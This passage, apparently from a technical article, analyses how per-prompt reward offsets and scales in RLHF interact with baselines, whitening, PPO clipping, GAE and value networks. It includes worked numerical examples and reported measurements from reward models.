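The best baseline is a weighted average of the rewards on that prompt, in which answers with larger direction vectors count for more. Weaver and Tao state the condition that leads to this formula and use it to confirm a result that Peter Dayan had found in 1990 for problems with two actions. Greensmith and colleagues prove the general version, for baselines that vary with the state and for constant ones. They also work out the price of any other choice:

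$$\mathrm{Var}(b)-\mathrm{Var}(b^*)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[F(x)\,\big(b(x)-b^*(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

Noise thus grows with the squared distance from the best baseline, weighted by $F$.

Developers train a value network to minimize squared error, so its target is the average reward $a(x)$, not $b^*$. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) make the same point about the widespread use of the mean reward as a baseline in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. The two baselines are equal at the start of the example, since $C=0$ there, but they differ as training proceeds. When prompt A's better response has reached a probability of 0.9, the average reward is $0.9\times 11+0.1\times 9=10.8$. Dayan's formula swaps the weights and gives $b^*=0.1\times 11+0.9\times 9=9.2$.

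The gradient at that point has an expected value of 0.18. Its standard deviation is 2.76 without a baseline, 0.48 with the average reward as baseline, and zero with $b^*$. The average reward is not the best baseline, but it removes 97% of the variance. It generally removes most of the variance when offsets are large, because the gap between $a$ and $b^*$ is $sC/F$, which is roughly on the order of the prompt's scale, whereas the offset can be any size. Either baseline is adequate for removing offsets.

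The weighted formula applies to language models because an answer gets one score and then the episode ends. Weaver and Tao's main theorem instead makes the long-run average reward the best constant baseline, but it covers tasks that never end, in the limit where future rewards count fully. Each action in such a task is followed by a very long stream of rewards, most of which it barely affects, so the link between reward and direction size fades. In their simulation of a three-state system, the best constant rose from about 0.6 of the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to nearly the average reward at 0.99.

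Han and Hu think the gap may matter for language models, because longer answers have larger direction vectors ($z$ is a sum over tokens) and length tends to correlate with reward. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical way to estimate $b^*$. If the tokens' gradients are about equally large and roughly orthogonal, $\|z\|^2$ is proportional to the number of tokens, and $b^*$ becomes a length-weighted average of the rewards. When a 100-token answer scores 0 and a 300-token answer scores 2, the plain average is 1 and the weighted average is 1.5.

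They tested this on three sets of mathematics problems against GRPO, a critic-free method that uses the plain average reward of several answers to the same question. Single-attempt accuracy differed by at most about half a percentage point, and GRPO was slightly ahead on one of the three sets. The baseline isn't the only difference between the methods, since GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Still, the results give no sign that training a value network to predict the average reduces accuracy much.

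### What a single constant can and cannot remove

Now restrict the baseline to one number $b$ for all prompts, as the reference bias does. The best such number is the average of $b^*(x)$ with weights $F(x)$. Putting it into the formula for excess variance leaves

$$\min_b\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[F(x)\,\big(b-b^*(x)\big)^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}[F]\cdot\mathrm{Var}_F\big(b^*(x)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_F$ is the variance across prompts when each counts in proportion to $F(x)$. A global shift can remove the noise from the average offset and nothing else. If A and B had offsets 30 and 10, the offsets would contribute a variance of 125 on average, and subtracting 20 would cut this to 25. With offsets of 10 and −10 the mean reward is already 0, a global shift subtracts nothing, and the variance stays at 25.

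Constant baselines did better in older work. In simulations of a three-state system, Greensmith and colleagues found that the best constant baseline did about as well as the best state-dependent one. But their rewards came from a defined task with a meaningful zero, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons can assign each state an arbitrary level.

Rescaling has even less effect. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) justifies batch standardization as a way to keep gradient variance low. In the example, the four possible rewards are 11, 9, −9 and −11, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10.05.

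| Sampled response | Reward | $z$ | Gradient, raw reward | Gradient, global whitening | Gradient, per-prompt baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 11 | +0.5 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| A, worse | 9 | −0.5 | −4.5 | −0.45 | 0.5 |
| B, better | −9 | +0.5 | −4.5 | −0.45 | 0.5 |
| B, worse | −11 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Mean | | | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | | | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
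| Mean divided by standard deviation | | | 0.1 | 0.1 | no noise |

Whitening reduces the variance from 25 to 0.25, but it also reduces the expected gradient from 0.5 to 0.05, so the ratio of the expected gradient to the standard deviation stays at 0.1. Half of the updates still point in the wrong direction, though each is a tenth as large. Dividing the learning rate by ten would have had the same effect on these updates.

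A baseline that equals each prompt's own offset fixes the problem completely. On prompt A it turns the rewards into $+1$ and $-1$, and both responses then give a gradient of exactly 0.5. A sampled good response pushes itself up, and a sampled bad response pushes itself down. (The variance is zero only because the example has two equally likely responses. With more responses, or after the probabilities have moved, some noise remains.)

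A value network removes part of a prompt's offset. If it misses prompt A's offset by $e$, the remaining noise has standard deviation $0.5\,|e|$, and the signal-to-noise ratio in the example is $s/|e|$. A network that predicts 9 for prompt A has learned 90% of the offset and reaches a ratio of 1, while one that predicts 9.9 reaches 10. The error therefore matters relative to how much the answers to that prompt differ. On a prompt whose answers differ by only $\pm0.1$, an error of 1 would leave the ratio at 0.1, as bad as no baseline at all on A. *$V_{0.5}$* (2026), a paper about a value model that serves as a prior for sampled rewards, gives a related bound on the variance of the gradient in terms of the baseline's mean squared error.

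### Differences in scale survive every global correction

A perfect value network has the same effect as setting both offsets to 0. If we do that and change prompt B's scale to 0.1, B's responses earn $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, while A's still earn $+1$ and $-1$. The gradients are then 0.5 for A and 0.05 for B.

The standard deviation over all four rewards is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(1^2+0.1^2)}=0.71.$$

Dividing by the pooled standard deviation gives $\pm1.41$ for prompt A and $\pm0.141$ for prompt B, which leaves the ratio at 10. The same is true of any global correction. If every reward becomes $c\,r+d$, the scale for prompt $x$ goes from $s(x)$ to $c\,s(x)$, and the $c$ cancels in the ratio between two prompts. A value network only subtracts a baseline, so it doesn't change the ratio either. Whitening the advantages afterward divides every prompt by the same number again. If the statistics change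 between batches, $c$ changes over time, but every prompt in a batch still gets the same $c$.

Clipping is an exception, because it isn't a shift or a rescaling. With the limit of 0.3 that Zheng and colleagues tried, A's whitened rewards shrink from 1.41 to 0.3 while B's stay at 0.141, so the ratio between them falls from 10 to about 2. But clipping also loses information, as the previous section described.

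The scale matters most when prompts push the same weights in opposite directions. Suppose increasing one shared weight makes responses longer on both prompts, but labelers prefer longer responses on A and shorter ones on B. A pulls the weight up with strength 0.5 and B pulls it down with strength 0.05. The net pull is 0.45 upward, so B's responses get longer even though labelers prefer them shorter. If the scales were equal, the two pulls would balance.

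The KL penalty makes scale matter in a further way, because it gives every prompt a finite destination. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the ideal policy from the first section with its normalizing constant:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

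An offset multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same $e^{a(x)/\beta}$, so it drops out. They state this as a lemma: reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy. A scale doesn't drop out. With two responses and a reference model that gives each of them 0.5, the better response ends up with probability

$$p^*=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{better}}-r_{\text{worse}}}{\beta}\right).$$

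For $\beta=1$, the probabilities are $\sigma(2)=0.88$ on A and $\sigma(0.2)=0.55$ on B. Global whitening increases the gaps to 2.81 and 0.281, and the probabilities to 0.94 and 0.57. The policy moves a little further from the reference on both prompts, but the gap on A is still ten times the gap on B.

The scale also sets how fast the policy travels. With $\Delta$ for the gap between the two rewards, the gradient of the full objective in the example is

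$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p\,(1-p)\,(\Delta-\beta\,\theta).$$

At the start $\theta$ is 0 and the gradient is proportional to $\Delta$, so A's logit moves ten times as fast as B's. The gradient reaches zero at $\theta=\Delta/\beta$, the logit of the optimum above. When $\beta$ is small, the logit's speed matters more than the location of the optimum. At $\beta=0.05$, the value that Huang and colleagues used, B's optimum would be 0.98 and A's would be above 0.999, but a training run of fixed length might stop well before B reached its optimum.

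### When a global rescaling only changes β or the step size

The raw rewards would also give 0.94 and 0.57 with $\beta=0.71$, because dividing the rewards by $\sigma$ before applying the penalty has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$, as the previous section showed. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 1.41 along with whitening restores 0.88 and 0.55.

Dividing the reward by $\sigma$ is exactly equivalent to changing $\beta$ only if $\sigma$ is the same for every prompt and throughout the run. If $\sigma$ drifts as the policy's answers change, the effective $\beta$ drifts too.

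Offsets can change the effective $\beta$ substantially. When the offsets in the example are 10 and −10, $\sigma$ is 10.05, so the effective $\beta$ rises about tenfold and the optimal probability of the better response falls from 0.88 to 0.55 on both prompts.

What remains after matching $\beta$ is a constant factor on the gradient, and Adam, the optimizer that Tajwar and colleagues used, mostly absorbs it. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and changes the weight by

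$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiply every gradient by $c$. Then $m$ becomes $c\,m$ and $\sqrt v$ becomes $c\sqrt v$, and the step is the same as before. A run with rewards ten times as large takes the same path, as long as nothing else in the system has a fixed size.

Several things in a real system may have one:

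- Many training scripts cap the norm of the gradient before Adam receives it. Larger rewards then hit the cap more often.
- If the loss contains an entropy bonus, or a value loss on weights that the policy shares, those terms don't grow with the rewards, and the balance changes.
- If $c$ changes during the run, $v$ lags behind. With the usual settings its memory is about a thousand steps, which can be a large part of an RLHF run, and the steps are too large or too small until it catches up.

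Experiments with Adam on an example like this one can also be misleading. Adam keeps a separate $v$ for every weight, and in the example every prompt has its own logit, so A and B would take steps of equal size. This would hide the difference in speed, though the optima would still be 0.88 and 0.55. In a language model all prompts share the same weights. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so it can't separately shrink the part that came from a prompt with a large scale.

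### Dividing by each prompt's own spread

Putting rewards on the same scale across prompts requires a divisor that depends on the prompt, so $r(x,y)/\sigma$ becomes $r(x,y)/s(x)$. In the example, dividing A's rewards by 1 and B's by 0.1 would give the better response an optimal probability of 0.88 on both prompts.

PPO as practitioners usually run it cannot obtain $s(x)$. It samples one answer per prompt, which is not enough to measure how far apart two answers would score. The value network predicts only an average. A second output could learn the spread, but none of the recipes in the previous section has one. Critic-free methods that sample several answers to the same prompt can compute a standard deviation from them, as GRPO does.

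A developer might not want this. Dividing by $s(x)$ is the same as giving each prompt its own penalty coefficient, $\beta\,s(x)$, which would be 0.1 for B and 1 for A. The penalty for moving away from the reference model would therefore be ten times weaker on B, where, according to the reward model, there is less to gain.

Rafailov and colleagues' equations show that when $\beta=1$ and the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the ideal policy chooses the better one at the rate the fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts people will prefer it. The 0.88 and 0.55 are therefore the labelers' preference rates. The labelers were almost indifferent on B, and a policy that picks each response about half the time reflects that. After equalizing, the policy would choose one of B's responses 88% of the time, although labelers preferred it only 55% of the time.

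The unequal optima also give more reward for the same total divergence. At the unequal optimum, the policy is 0.328 nats from the reference on A and 0.005 on B, and its average rewards on the two prompts add up to 0.77. If the same total divergence were split evenly, the probability would be 0.78 on both prompts and the rewards would add up to 0.62, a fifth less.

The reward model's errors also make up a larger share of the variance when a prompt's spread is small. Suppose every score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. This error accounts for 1% of the variance between responses on A and half of it on B. Dividing by each prompt's measured spread gives both prompts the same weight in the update, despite B's larger share of error.

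All three objections assume that the reward model's units are accurate, but noise in the labels distorts them. If B's small scale comes from labelers who lacked the expertise to see a real difference, then 0.55 understates how much better the good response is, and equalizing moves the policy in the right direction. About 87% of the labels would have to be coin flips to turn a true preference rate of 88% into an observed 55%. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in scale, though it could easily explain a 1.5-fold difference.

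The comparisons alone can't show which case applies, because near-ties and badly labeled pairs both have win rates close to one half in the data. A developer could find out by sending a sample of these pairs to more careful labelers. The win rates of real near-ties would stay close to 55%, and those of pairs with a hidden difference would move towards 88%.

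## Where PPO's details break the cancellation

The proof that offsets cancel applies to a plain policy gradient with a baseline that does not depend on the sampled token. PPO differs from this setting in several ways. Some of these differences matter only until the value network has learned an offset, but others would remain even if the network predicted every prompt's average reward perfectly.

### A shift that the value network has not learned

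Suppose the value network predicts expected rewards correctly, and then the final reward of every answer to a prompt rises by $c$. Only the last prediction error contains the final reward, so only that one changes, by $c$. GAE multiplies a prediction error $l$ steps ahead by $\lambda^l$ (with $\gamma=1$), so in an answer of $T$ tokens

$$\text{error in }\hat A_t = c\,\lambda^{T-t}.$$

The last token receives the whole error for any value of $\lambda$. *TPPO* (2026), a paper on PPO for reasoning models, points out that the advantage at that token is always the reward minus the predicted value. In the summarization setup of Huang and colleagues, with $\lambda=0.95$ and 53 tokens, the error falls to $0.95^{52}c$, or about $0.07c$, at the first token.

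This error doesn't cancel like a baseline, because $T$ depends on tokens that the policy has yet to sample. If the answer's length were fixed in advance, the error would be a constant at each position and would cancel. Suppose the policy can either end a summary now or write 20 more tokens. The advantage of ending contains $c$. If the policy continues, the advantage of the next token contains $0.95^{20}c = 0.36c$. The difference of $0.64c$ acts like an extra reward for stopping. With $c=2$ it is 1.28, more than the score gap at which 73% of people prefer one answer to another. A negative $c$ makes stopping look worse and so favors longer answers. The formula gives the direction of this effect, but its size in a real run depends on how long $c$ lasts.

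The same algebra covers any error in the value network. Let $e_t$ be the amount by which $V(h_t)$ exceeds the true expected reward. Substituting this into GAE adds

$$-e_t+(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}e_{t+l}$$

to the advantage. The first term depends only on the tokens so far, so it is a baseline and cancels on average. The second depends on tokens that come later, and it is zero only if $\lambda=1$ or the later errors happen to cancel. This agrees with a result in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*: $\lambda<1$ biases the gradient only when the value function is inaccurate, and $\lambda=1$ never does. More samples reduce noise but leave this bias in place.

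Initializing the value network from the reward model is common and produces such errors, because the reward model's loss trains only its output at the end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues initialize it this way and print the reward model's outputs for one summary that ends "leave me alone?". The model outputs −4.63 after "leave", −3.93 after "me", −1.83 after "alone" and 0.24 after the question mark, and the final score is 0.65. If an exact copy served as the value network, the prediction errors for "alone" and for the question mark would each be about +2.1. PPO would credit each of those tokens with about two points because untrained outputs happen to rise near the end of a summary. Hu and colleagues freeze the policy at the start of training so that the value network can adjust first, and Zheng and colleagues pre-train the value network for a similar purpose.

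The main experiments in *TPPO* use $\lambda=1$. Recent papers on training with long answers suggest that a value slightly below 1 can be better. *Le Critique* (2026) compares $\lambda=1$ with 0.999888. At the lower value, the first token of an 8,192-token answer receives about 40% of the final reward's signal, whereas with $\lambda=0.95$ it would receive practically none. The lower value gave clearly higher rewards than $\lambda=1$ on a set of reasoning tasks.

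*VAPO* (2025) therefore ties $\lambda$ to the answer's length $L$, and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gives a version of the rule:

$$\lambda(L)=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The weight of the final prediction error at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for any length, or 8% at the paper's preferred $\alpha=0.4$. In the paper's comparison, a fixed $\lambda=0.99$ fitted the training set fastest but then lost validation performance. Setting $\lambda=1$ avoided that decline but learned more slowly, and the adaptive rule gave the best compromise.

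The rule also reduces the false reward for stopping in long answers. With $\alpha=0.4$, the error differs by about $0.02c$ between ending at 2,000 tokens and writing 20 more, compared with $0.64c$ at a fixed $\lambda=0.95$. For a 53-token summary the rule gives $\lambda=0.953$, which is almost the same as the fixed value.

### Clipping the probability ratio

The probability ratios $\rho$ that let PPO reuse a batch preserve the cancellation by themselves, because the old probabilities drop out:

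$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,c\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=c\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0.$$

Clipping does not preserve the cancellation. As Wu and colleagues note, the sign of the advantage determines whether the limit is $1+\varepsilon$ or $1-\varepsilon$. An offset can change that sign.

Consider a prompt with two one-token answers, with rewards $+1$ and $-1$. The policy chooses the better one with probability 0.9, so the average reward is 0.8 and the correct advantages are 0.2 and −1.8. Let $c$ be the part of the offset that the value network has not learned, and let $\varepsilon=0.2$, as in Huang and colleagues' runs. The table gives the slope of PPO's expected objective as the better answer's probability $p$ rises from 0.9. A positive slope pushes $p$ up.

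| Missed offset $c$ | Advantages (better, worse) | Slope for $p$ from 0.90 to 0.92 | Slope above 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, −1.8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.2, 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
| −3 | −2.8, −4.8 | 2 | −2.8 |

The offsets cancel until $p$ reaches 0.92, where the worse answer's probability has fallen to 0.8 times its old value. Above that point, PPO's clipping ignores the worse answer if its advantage is negative. With $c=0$, a weak push toward the better answer remains. With $c=3$, both advantages are positive, so clipping doesn't apply and PPO can move the policy as far as the remaining steps allow. With $c=-3$, the better answer's negative advantage pushes $p$ back to 0.92.

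The distortion from a missed offset depends on which answers are already likely, so a positive offset does not always mean larger steps. If the better answer starts at probability 0.1, $p$ rises only to 0.12 with an offset of 3, but to 0.28 with an offset of −3. Even a small missed offset can matter. In the first row of the table, an error of just over 0.2 in the wrong direction makes the better answer's advantage negative.

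Huang and colleagues take four gradient steps per batch. At the first step, every ratio is 1, so clipping cannot disturb the cancellation. They disable dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, partly to keep the ratios at 1 in that first step.

### How quickly the value network can catch up

Both distortions shrink as the value network learns the offset, but its own training targets can slow that learning. If the target at each token is the old prediction plus the GAE advantage, a new shift $c$ enters the first token's target with the same weight of 0.07. Even if the value network fitted its targets perfectly after every batch, it would have learned 7% of the shift at the first token after one batch, 26% after two and about half after three. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) describes a variant with a separate $\lambda$ for the value network's targets, typically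 1. With $\lambda = 1$, every target contains the whole shift from the start, and the policy can still use a lower $\lambda$.

Value clipping is a stricter brake. Huang and colleagues clip the value loss with a coefficient of 0.2, and Zheng and colleagues also clip it. In the usual form, with $G$ for the target and $V_{\text{old}}$ for the prediction when the policy wrote the batch, the loss is

$$\max\Big[(V-G)^2,\ \big(V_{\text{old}}+\text{clip}(V-V_{\text{old}},-0.2,0.2)-G\big)^2\Big].$$

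Suppose PPO clips the value loss with a range of 0.2, and the target is 10 above the old prediction. Once $V$ has risen by 0.2, the clipped loss term is larger than the unclipped one and no longer changes with $V$, so its gradient is zero. The network therefore needs at least 50 batches to learn an offset of 10.

Fifty batches may not matter much for a shift common to all prompts, since a run of a million answers in batches of 512 has almost 2,000. Offsets that differ between prompts are harder to learn. Huang and colleagues' run uses each of its 116,722 posts eight or nine times. If the network learned about a post only from that post, value clipping would let its prediction move by no more than about 1.7 over the whole run. Real networks share weights between prompts, so updates from other prompts can move a prediction past this limit. But this generalization helps only with the part of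 the offset that follows some pattern across prompts.

Dividing all rewards by 2 reduces an offset of 10 to 5 while the limit stays at 0.2, so the minimum number of batches falls from 50 to 25. Changing $\beta$ and the learning rate instead would not lower this minimum.

### Moving statistics and PopArt

Reward normalization can itself create shifts. If a running mean moves from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ while the standard deviation $\sigma$ stays the same, every reward changes by $(\mu-\mu')/\sigma$, and the value network's predictions are off by that amount on every prompt. The shifts are small when the statistics cover a long history, because they then move slowly, but single-batch statistics change the offset and scale of the value target at every step.

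In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) used PPO's value network to guide the search for better answers after training. A fixed normalization caused little trouble, because its mean and standard deviation stay constant during PPO and developers can save them. Batch whitening left the value network's scale unknown, so the team could not add its predictions to raw per-token rewards. They had trained their chatbot with whitening and a varying KL coefficient, so they left the KL penalties out of the search.

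PopArt, the classical answer to moving targets, comes from game-playing agents. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, wanted one set of hyperparameters to work on Atari games whose rewards differ enormously. The name abbreviates "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The network's last layer computes a normalized prediction $n=w\cdot f+b$ from features $f$, and the prediction in the original units is

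$$V=\sigma n+\mu.$$

Training fits $n$ to the normalized target $(G-\mu)/\sigma$. Whenever the statistics change to $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, PopArt also changes the last layer:

$$w'=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w,\qquad b'=\frac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu'}{\sigma'}.$$

With $\mu=1$, $\sigma=2$, $w\cdot f=0.4$ and $b=0.1$, the normalized prediction is $n=w\cdot f+b=0.5$ and the value is $V=\sigma n+\mu=2$. If the statistics move to $\mu'=2$ and $\sigma'=2.5$ without a correction, the value jumps to $2.5\times0.5+2=3.25$, although the network's weights have not changed. PopArt changes $w\cdot f$ to 0.32 and $b$ to −0.32, so $n=0$ and $V$ is still 2. The normalized advantage is $(G-V)/\sigma$, so the mean drops out and only the division by $\sigma$ remains.

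*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a small test of PopArt on the game Catch. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, a standard actor-critic agent scored 0.002 without PopArt and 0.996 with it. With ordinary rewards, the agent did well either way (0.993 without PopArt and 0.975 with it). With rewards divided by 1,000, both versions failed, so PopArt helped with large rewards but not with tiny ones.

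PopArt with a single $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is still a global normalization. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, found that this was not enough for one agent learning many games at once, so they gave each game its own statistics and its own output in the value network. The policy did not receive the game's identity. PopArt raised the agent's median score on 57 Atari games from 60% to 111% of human performance. Without reward clipping, the median was 107% with PopArt and 0.3% without it.

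An RLHF developer could copy this design with one pair of statistics for each category of prompts, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. That would remove differences in average offset and scale between categories, but not between prompts in the same category. Statistics for each prompt would be too noisy because there are only eight or nine answers per post over a whole run. Dividing by a category's $\sigma$ also gives small differences in one category the same weight as large ones in another, which has the drawbacks discussed for dividing by each prompt's own spread.

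### What the non-invariance lemma holds fixed

Wu and colleagues call an algorithm invariant if, given the same prompts and answers, it makes identical policy updates for any two reward functions that differ only by a function $\delta(x)$ of the prompt. They prove that DPO and their own pairwise method are invariant and that PPO is not, "given the same initialization of V". For a given sampled token and value network, they show that adding $\delta(x)$ to the final reward changes the GAE advantage by $\delta(x)$ times a power of $\lambda\gamma$. (They write the exponent as $T-t+1$. It should be $T-t$, since the last token's advantage changes by the full $\delta(x)$, but this does not affect the argument.) Because $\delta(x)$ can be any number, it can change the advantage to any value, which changes the update.

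The lemma holds the value network fixed while the reward changes. If the value network instead absorbs the shift, its prediction at every token of the answer becomes $V(h_t)+\delta(x)$. At each token before the last, the prediction error is the next prediction minus the current one, so $\delta(x)$ cancels (again with $\gamma=1$). It also cancels at the last token, where both the reward and the prediction contain it. Every prediction error is therefore unchanged, and so is every advantage, for any $\lambda$. PPO then makes the same update to the policy, with or without ratio clipping. The non-invariance therefore disappears when the value network has learned the shift exactly. Wu and colleagues give the same condition for the one-token case, where the advantages agree if and only if the two value functions differ by $\delta(x)$.

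The lemma also compares updates on a fixed sample, which is stricter than comparing them on average. With $\lambda=1$ and no clipping, the expected gradient is correct even if the value network has not learned the shift, so the two updates differ only by noise. The lemma does not distinguish this noise from a lasting bias.

A real value network can absorb a shift that is constant across prompts by changing only the bias of its last layer, but to absorb an arbitrary $\delta(x)$ it must learn a separate number for every prompt. A value network that starts as a copy of the reward model has an advantage here because its weights already compute the prompt features that produce the shift, although its value estimates before the end of the answer may be far off.

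### Offsets that remain after the value network has learned them

Some steps change the reward in a way that no value network can undo. The fixed reward for an answer that never ends is the clearest case. A finished answer earns $a(x)+s(x)u(x,y)$ and an unfinished one earns −1, so only finished answers receive the offset. Working out the gradient of the expected reward gives

$$\big(a(x)+1\big)\,\nabla P(\text{finished})+s(x)\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[u\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{finished}}\big],$$

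where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{finished}}$ is 1 for a finished answer and 0 otherwise. The offset multiplies the gradient of the probability of finishing. If $a(x)$ is above −1, the first term trains the policy to end its answers. If $a(x)$ is below −1, it trains the policy not to end them. A perfect value network leaves this expression unchanged, because the offset is now part of the true difference between two kinds of answer.

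A reference bias shifts all the $a(x)$ together and leaves the −1 unchanged. This could matter because average reward scores can vary widely between training runs. Huang and colleagues' 2.8-billion-parameter reward model had an average score of 0.9 on the validation set, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between runs that differed only in their random seed. Without a correction, −1 would be nearly two points below average in a typical run, but above average in a run whose average was one standard deviation lower. With a reference bias, −1 is always one point below the average score of the reference summaries.

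The average over prompts is a poor guide to any single prompt, and the effect of scoring unfinished summaries at −1 also changes as the policy improves. On the post from earlier where the supervised model's summary scored −3.42, leaving the summary unfinished would have raised the score by 2.4 points. The trained PPO model's summary of the same post scored 2.87, so by then leaving it unfinished would have lowered the score by 3.9 points. Even so, Huang and colleagues report that their final models always end their summaries. It may have helped that their supervised models had already learned from reference summaries that end properly.

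Reward clipping makes the scale of a prompt's rewards depend on its offset. In the earlier example, rewards for answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the pooled standard deviation is 2.24. On a prompt with offset 0, answers one standard deviation above and below average have normalized rewards 0.89 apart. On a prompt with offset 4, their normalized rewards would be 2.24 and 1.34, but clipping at 2 lowers the first to 2 and shrinks the gap to 0.66. On a prompt with offset 6, both answers get 2, and the prompt contributes no gradient. Clipping first removes differences among the best answers on prompts with high offsets and among the worst answers on prompts with low offsets.

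Clipping was standard for Atari agents, and van Hasselt and colleagues developed PopArt partly to avoid it. Eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, which clipping reduces to 1, the same as one point in Pong. The agent then learns to seek frequent rewards instead of large ones, and it may play quite differently.

A discount factor below 1 also has a lasting effect. With $\gamma=0.99$, the offset counts in full if the policy ends the answer now but only $0.99^{20}=0.82$ times as much if it writes 20 more tokens. A positive offset therefore favors shorter answers and a negative one favors longer answers, even with a perfect value network. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) notes that language-model training commonly sets $\gamma=1$ to avoid penalizing long completions. This setting also prevents offsets from changing which answers the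 objective favors.

### What a reference bias adds to advantage whitening

Most PPO implementations whiten advantages over a batch, and so does *REINFORCE++* (2025), a critic-free method. If every advantage in the batch contains the same error $c$, subtracting the batch mean removes it exactly and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. With $\lambda=1$, a reference bias therefore does not affect the whitened advantages, even at the first step, before the value network has learned the shift. The 2019 code of Ziegler and colleagues subtracts the mean from advantages, so its policy updates have this protection.

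With $\lambda=0.95$, a common reward shift of $c$ causes a different advantage error at each token. In a 53-token answer the errors average $0.35c$, so whitening leaves $+0.65c$ at the last token and $-0.28c$ at the first. Subtracting a constant also doesn't remove the false reward for stopping, which comes from the difference between the errors of short and long answers. A reference bias removes the common shift before GAE spreads it over the tokens. With it, a value network with clipped updates doesn't need dozens of batches to catch up, and the −1 for unfinished answers has a consistent meaning.

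These benefits depend on where the developer puts the bias. Huang and colleagues store it in the reward model's output layer, so a value network that starts as a copy of the reward model can inherit it. Copying the weights first and then subtracting the constant outside the network introduces a new offset between the value predictions and the rewards. If the raw scores average 4.8, as they did on the validation set for the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, the value network's predictions start 4.8 points too high on every prompt. Until training corrects this, GAE with $\lambda=0.95$ makes ending a summary look about 3 points worse than writing 20 more tokens.

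## Measurements of how reward scores differ between prompts

In open reward models, average scores differ between prompts about as much as scores differ between answers to the same prompt. The worked examples above used offsets ten times the scale, so they exaggerate the noise that real offsets cause. Real offsets also carry some information, because on some data people rate answers highly for the prompts with high average scores.

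### The average level changes between training runs

Huang and colleagues trained reward models of each size with four random seeds and used them to score a validation set of summaries. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation across seeds.

| Parameters | Mean score | Standard deviation of scores | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 1.66 ± 0.09 | −5.5 | 8.3 |
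| 2.8 billion | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 1.36 ± 0.21 | −5.0 | 6.0 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 1.91 ± 0.08 | −3.0 | 11.8 |

The mean depends heavily on the seed, most of all for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, while the spread varies by only 4% to 15%. This is expected if the comparisons constrain differences between scores but not their level.

These scores almost certainly don't include the reference bias, though the paper doesn't say. With the bias, the average reference summary scores 0, so a mean of 4.78 would put the average validation summary 2.5 standard deviations above the average human-written one. Individual scores printed in the paper also suggest this. The 6.9-billion-parameter model gave two of the supervised model's summaries −3.42 and −3.99, which probably include the bias, and both are below −3.0, the average lowest score on the whole validation set.

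The table therefore shows the shift that a reference bias removes. It does not show how rewards differ between posts, because each standard deviation is computed over all posts together and so combines their offsets and scales in one number.

### How much of the variation lies between prompts

*Poolwise*, by Mateusz Modrzejewski and Tomasz Radzikowski, separates the two. Its between-prompt variance share is an intraclass correlation, which in the notation used here is

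$$S=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(a(x)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(a(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(x)^2\big]}.$$

It is 0 if every prompt has the same average score, and it approaches 1 if answers to the same prompt score almost alike.

The main analysis covers six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings. The researchers scored responses from HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two public datasets in which people rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. On HelpSteer2, the share ranged from 0.34 to 0.64 across the six models and was −0.01, effectively zero, for the human ratings. On HelpSteer, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.65 across eighteen models and was 0.26 for the human ratings.

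A share of 0.34 means that the standard deviation of the offsets is 0.7 times the typical spread within a prompt, and a share of 0.64 means that it is 1.3 times that spread. If the length of the gradient's direction vectors is unrelated to the scores, $S$ is also roughly the fraction of the gradient variance remaining after the best global shift that a perfect value network would remove. Removing 34% to 64% of the variance has about the same effect as making the batch 1.5 to 2.8 times larger.

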